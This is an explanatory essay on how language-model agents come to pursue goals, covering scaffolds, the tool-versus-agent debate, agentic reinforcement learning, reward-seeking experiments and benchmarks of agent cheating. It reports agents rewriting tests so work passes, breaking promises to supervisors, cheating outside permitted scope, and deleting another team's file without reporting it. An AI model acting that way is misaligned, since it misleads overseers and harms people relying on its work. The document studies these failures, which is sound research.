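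AlphaZero's goal comes from the rules of chess, which score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. If a programmer swapped the signs, the same code would train a program that plays to lose.

### A language model in a loop

A language-model agent's scaffold is the code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its outputs or passes them on. A simple one takes only a few dozen lines.

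Suppose a user types "Make the failing test pass" into a programming agent. The test checks a function that adds up a shopping bill. The scaffold sends the model this instruction and a list of commands the scaffold can carry out, such as reading or changing a file and running the tests. The model continues the text with the command to run the tests, which it generates as a string of tokens like any other. The scaffold detects the command, runs the tests and adds the result to the text, which shows that the total was 11 instead of 12. Then it sends the whole text back to the model.

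On the second call, the model writes a command to read the file containing the function, and the scaffold adds the file's contents. On the third, the model writes a corrected line, which the scaffold saves. On the fourth, the model writes a command to run the tests again, and they pass. On the fifth, it writes that the job is done, and the scaffold stops because the output contains no command.

The goal is in the sentence the user typed. The scaffold sends that sentence with every call, so the network doesn't have to store the goal between calls. But the user asked only for the test to pass, and the model could also make it pass by changing the test to expect 11. Whether it does depends on its training.

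| System | What the learned function gives | What ordinary code does | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player | A value for each action | Picks the highest | The reward, based on the game's score |
| AlphaZero | Move probabilities and an expected result | Searches through continuations | The rules that score the final position |
| Language-model agent | Probabilities for the next token | Carries out commands and returns the results | The user's instruction, plus whatever training favoured |

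The difference in the last row explains much of why agents are popular. The Atari player needed new training for every goal, whereas a person can give a language model a new goal in a sentence. In Veedrac's story about paperclips, the model had to suggest the program that would call it in a loop, but in practice people willingly wrote such programs themselves.

### Would people stop at tools?

People who worried about AI had argued about this before the Atari player existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute now known as MIRI for neglecting what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't make anyone take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could also work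 as a tool, and that this would avoid much of the danger MIRI worried about.

Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. A route is easy to judge because drivers care about little besides time and distance. A plan to cure a disease has more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool has to select which ones to report. To select well, it needs an accurate model of what people care about, and the difficulty of creating one also makes a safe agent hard to build. In the story of the burning building, a tool that reported only how far the mother would end up from the building would give the explosion a high rating.

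Karnofsky was right that very capable tools were possible and would be useful. The first widely used chatbots only answered questions. But users can turn such a tool into an agent with a few dozen lines of code, and nothing in the tool's design stops them. Yudkowsky's reply was also only partly right. Today's language models contain a great deal of information about what people care about, and nearly any of them would produce an answer that mentions that the explosion kills the mother. A system with that information might still leave the important consequence out of its report, so the person reading the report is not a complete safeguard.

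Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. One economic reason is that waiting for a person is slow. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model needs 10 seconds for each, and a person needs two minutes to approve each one. The task takes just over 8 minutes without approvals and about 108 minutes with them, so a company that trusts its agent has a strong incentive to stop requiring approval.

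The other reason is that agents can learn better, since they choose what to look at and what to try. For example, a player who chooses the questions can find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 in at most ten, by asking each time whether it is above the middle of the remaining range. If the thresholds were chosen at random instead, the player would need about 1,500 answers on average.

Gwern's prediction fits late 2026 best. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that work together as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. Developers also now train models on the results of the models' own actions, much as the argument about learning suggested. People still use tools that don't act by themselves when they want only an answer, such as a hospital risk score. The argument explains why people build agents,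 but it doesn't show that the agents will have bad goals.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to automate research and development task by task, producing an ever wider range of services, including the development of new services, rather than a single superhuman mind. Language translation was his example of a service that could become superintelligent and still be safe. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler argued that a fully general agent offers no compelling value beyond what services can provide, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

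Drexler also responded to the fear that a powerful adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan would earn a client 10 but is so dull that only 30% of clients would follow it. A more appealing plan would earn 6, and 90% would follow it. If training scores the adviser on clients' actual results, the dull plan averages 3 and the appealing one 5.4, so the adviser learns to recommend what people will accept. It would also score higher by making its advice more persuasive. If training instead scores each plan by what it would earn *if followed*, the adviser recommends the dull plan and gains nothing by being persuasive. He conceded that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, which is close to what happened with flattery in chatbots.

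Drexler's picture describes the AI products of 2026 better than the systems inside them. Most agents get a limited task and stop when they finish it, and companies develop, test and replace them like other software. Drexler thought developers would do best to build broad abilities by combining well-focused parts, but the same general model may now translate a letter, repair a program and plan an experiment. Much of the specialisation comes from the prompt and the scaffold, so an agent with a limited task may still run on a model with broad abilities. Customers evidently found value in general agents as well. Drexler warned that services could make dangerous agents easier to develop, and that the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour needed more study.

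### Training on what the actions achieve

A scaffold can turn a pure text predictor into an agent, but usually a clumsy one. The predictor learned what people write, and people seldom write down every command, error message and correction in a long task. Developers therefore added reinforcement learning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language model developers had mainly used it to fit models to human preferences, but between 2024 and 2026 it became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

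Bengio distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on text. The first rewards a model for reaching correct answers after a private chain of thought. The second, alignment training, rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that AI systems predict they would approve of. In the third, "agentic training", the model learns to use software tools and deal with people to complete tasks. The model runs in a loop like the one with the shopping bill, and the reward depends on the outcome.

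Suppose a programming model honestly repairs the code in 99% of its runs and changes the test in 1%. Honest repairs pass half the time, and changing the test always works. If each round of training fits the model to its successful runs, the odds of changing the test double every round, and the share of runs that change it rises from 1% to 91% after ten rounds. Unlike in text prediction, the model's behavior changes here because one kind of action passes the test more often, with no change in how people write.

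If a reviewer catches 60% of the changed tests, though, changing the test succeeds only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for honest repairs. After ten rounds, the model changes the test in about 0.1% of its runs.

A model given agentic training still outputs text, but it is no longer trained only to predict text. Agentic training selects parameters for the effects of the model's outputs, at least in practice environments. This is nearly the opposite of the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues want for Scientist AI.

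### What "seek" means

Bengio calls models trained this way goal-seeking, because they learn to compute the effects of actions and choose actions that achieve certain goals. The network receives no rewards after training, but it still behaves as if it did. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that work. Since staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, Bengio expects capable systems to do both without being asked.

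Bengio uses "seek" and "try" only as shorthand to help predict what a system will do, as one might speak of a plant seeking sunlight, without claiming that the system is conscious or has humanlike intent. He wrote the essay in September 2026, after months in which AI agents had escaped supposedly secure environments, hacked into companies and secretly cooperated (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that words like "rogue" make good headlines but obscure important issues. The objection is fair, because "rogue" suggests that the system decided to rebel and draws attention away from the company that built and ran it. It applies less to Bengio's usage, which he says does not excuse developers and which leads to testable predictions.

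One such prediction is that a model trained by reward will behave as if it wants the reward. Turner doubted this, arguing that training might instead strengthen computations about the task. The two possibilities are hard to distinguish because they usually produce the same behaviour, since the program that scores the model, the grader, mostly rewards what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

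Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it needed that tool to complete the task.

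| Saved version of o3 | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On questions of programming style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though not equally on every test. When researchers compared other authorities with each other, such as users or a fictional EU law, the model's tendency to side with any of them changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions simply paid more attention to the documents. In another case, a late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

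This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its beliefs about reward, which Turner's argument gave little reason to expect. But the evidence comes from one training run and versions of the model that never went through safety training. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval as a means to another goal.

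Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model might always skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker, however, might never cheat if it expects its grader to notice.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

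Small differences mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. Even models from the same company differ greatly, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Capable agents therefore don't inevitably cheat often.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is close to the failure Yudkowsky expected from tools, because the person in charge never heard about the consequence that mattered.

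A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, meaning actions outside the permitted scope or against the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An automated monitor may have missed some cases.

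How often agents cheat also depends on what the scaffold shows them. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

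These agents could have been continuing a pattern in their input, as a text predictor would, or they could have learned from the record that a shortcut was available. Either way, the behaviour comes from the whole system, not just the network. An engineer could probably reduce copying by having the scaffold delete rejected cheats instead of labelling them. That wouldn't affect the third of agents that cheated before there was anything to copy. To address those, developers would have to change the instructions, the check or the training.
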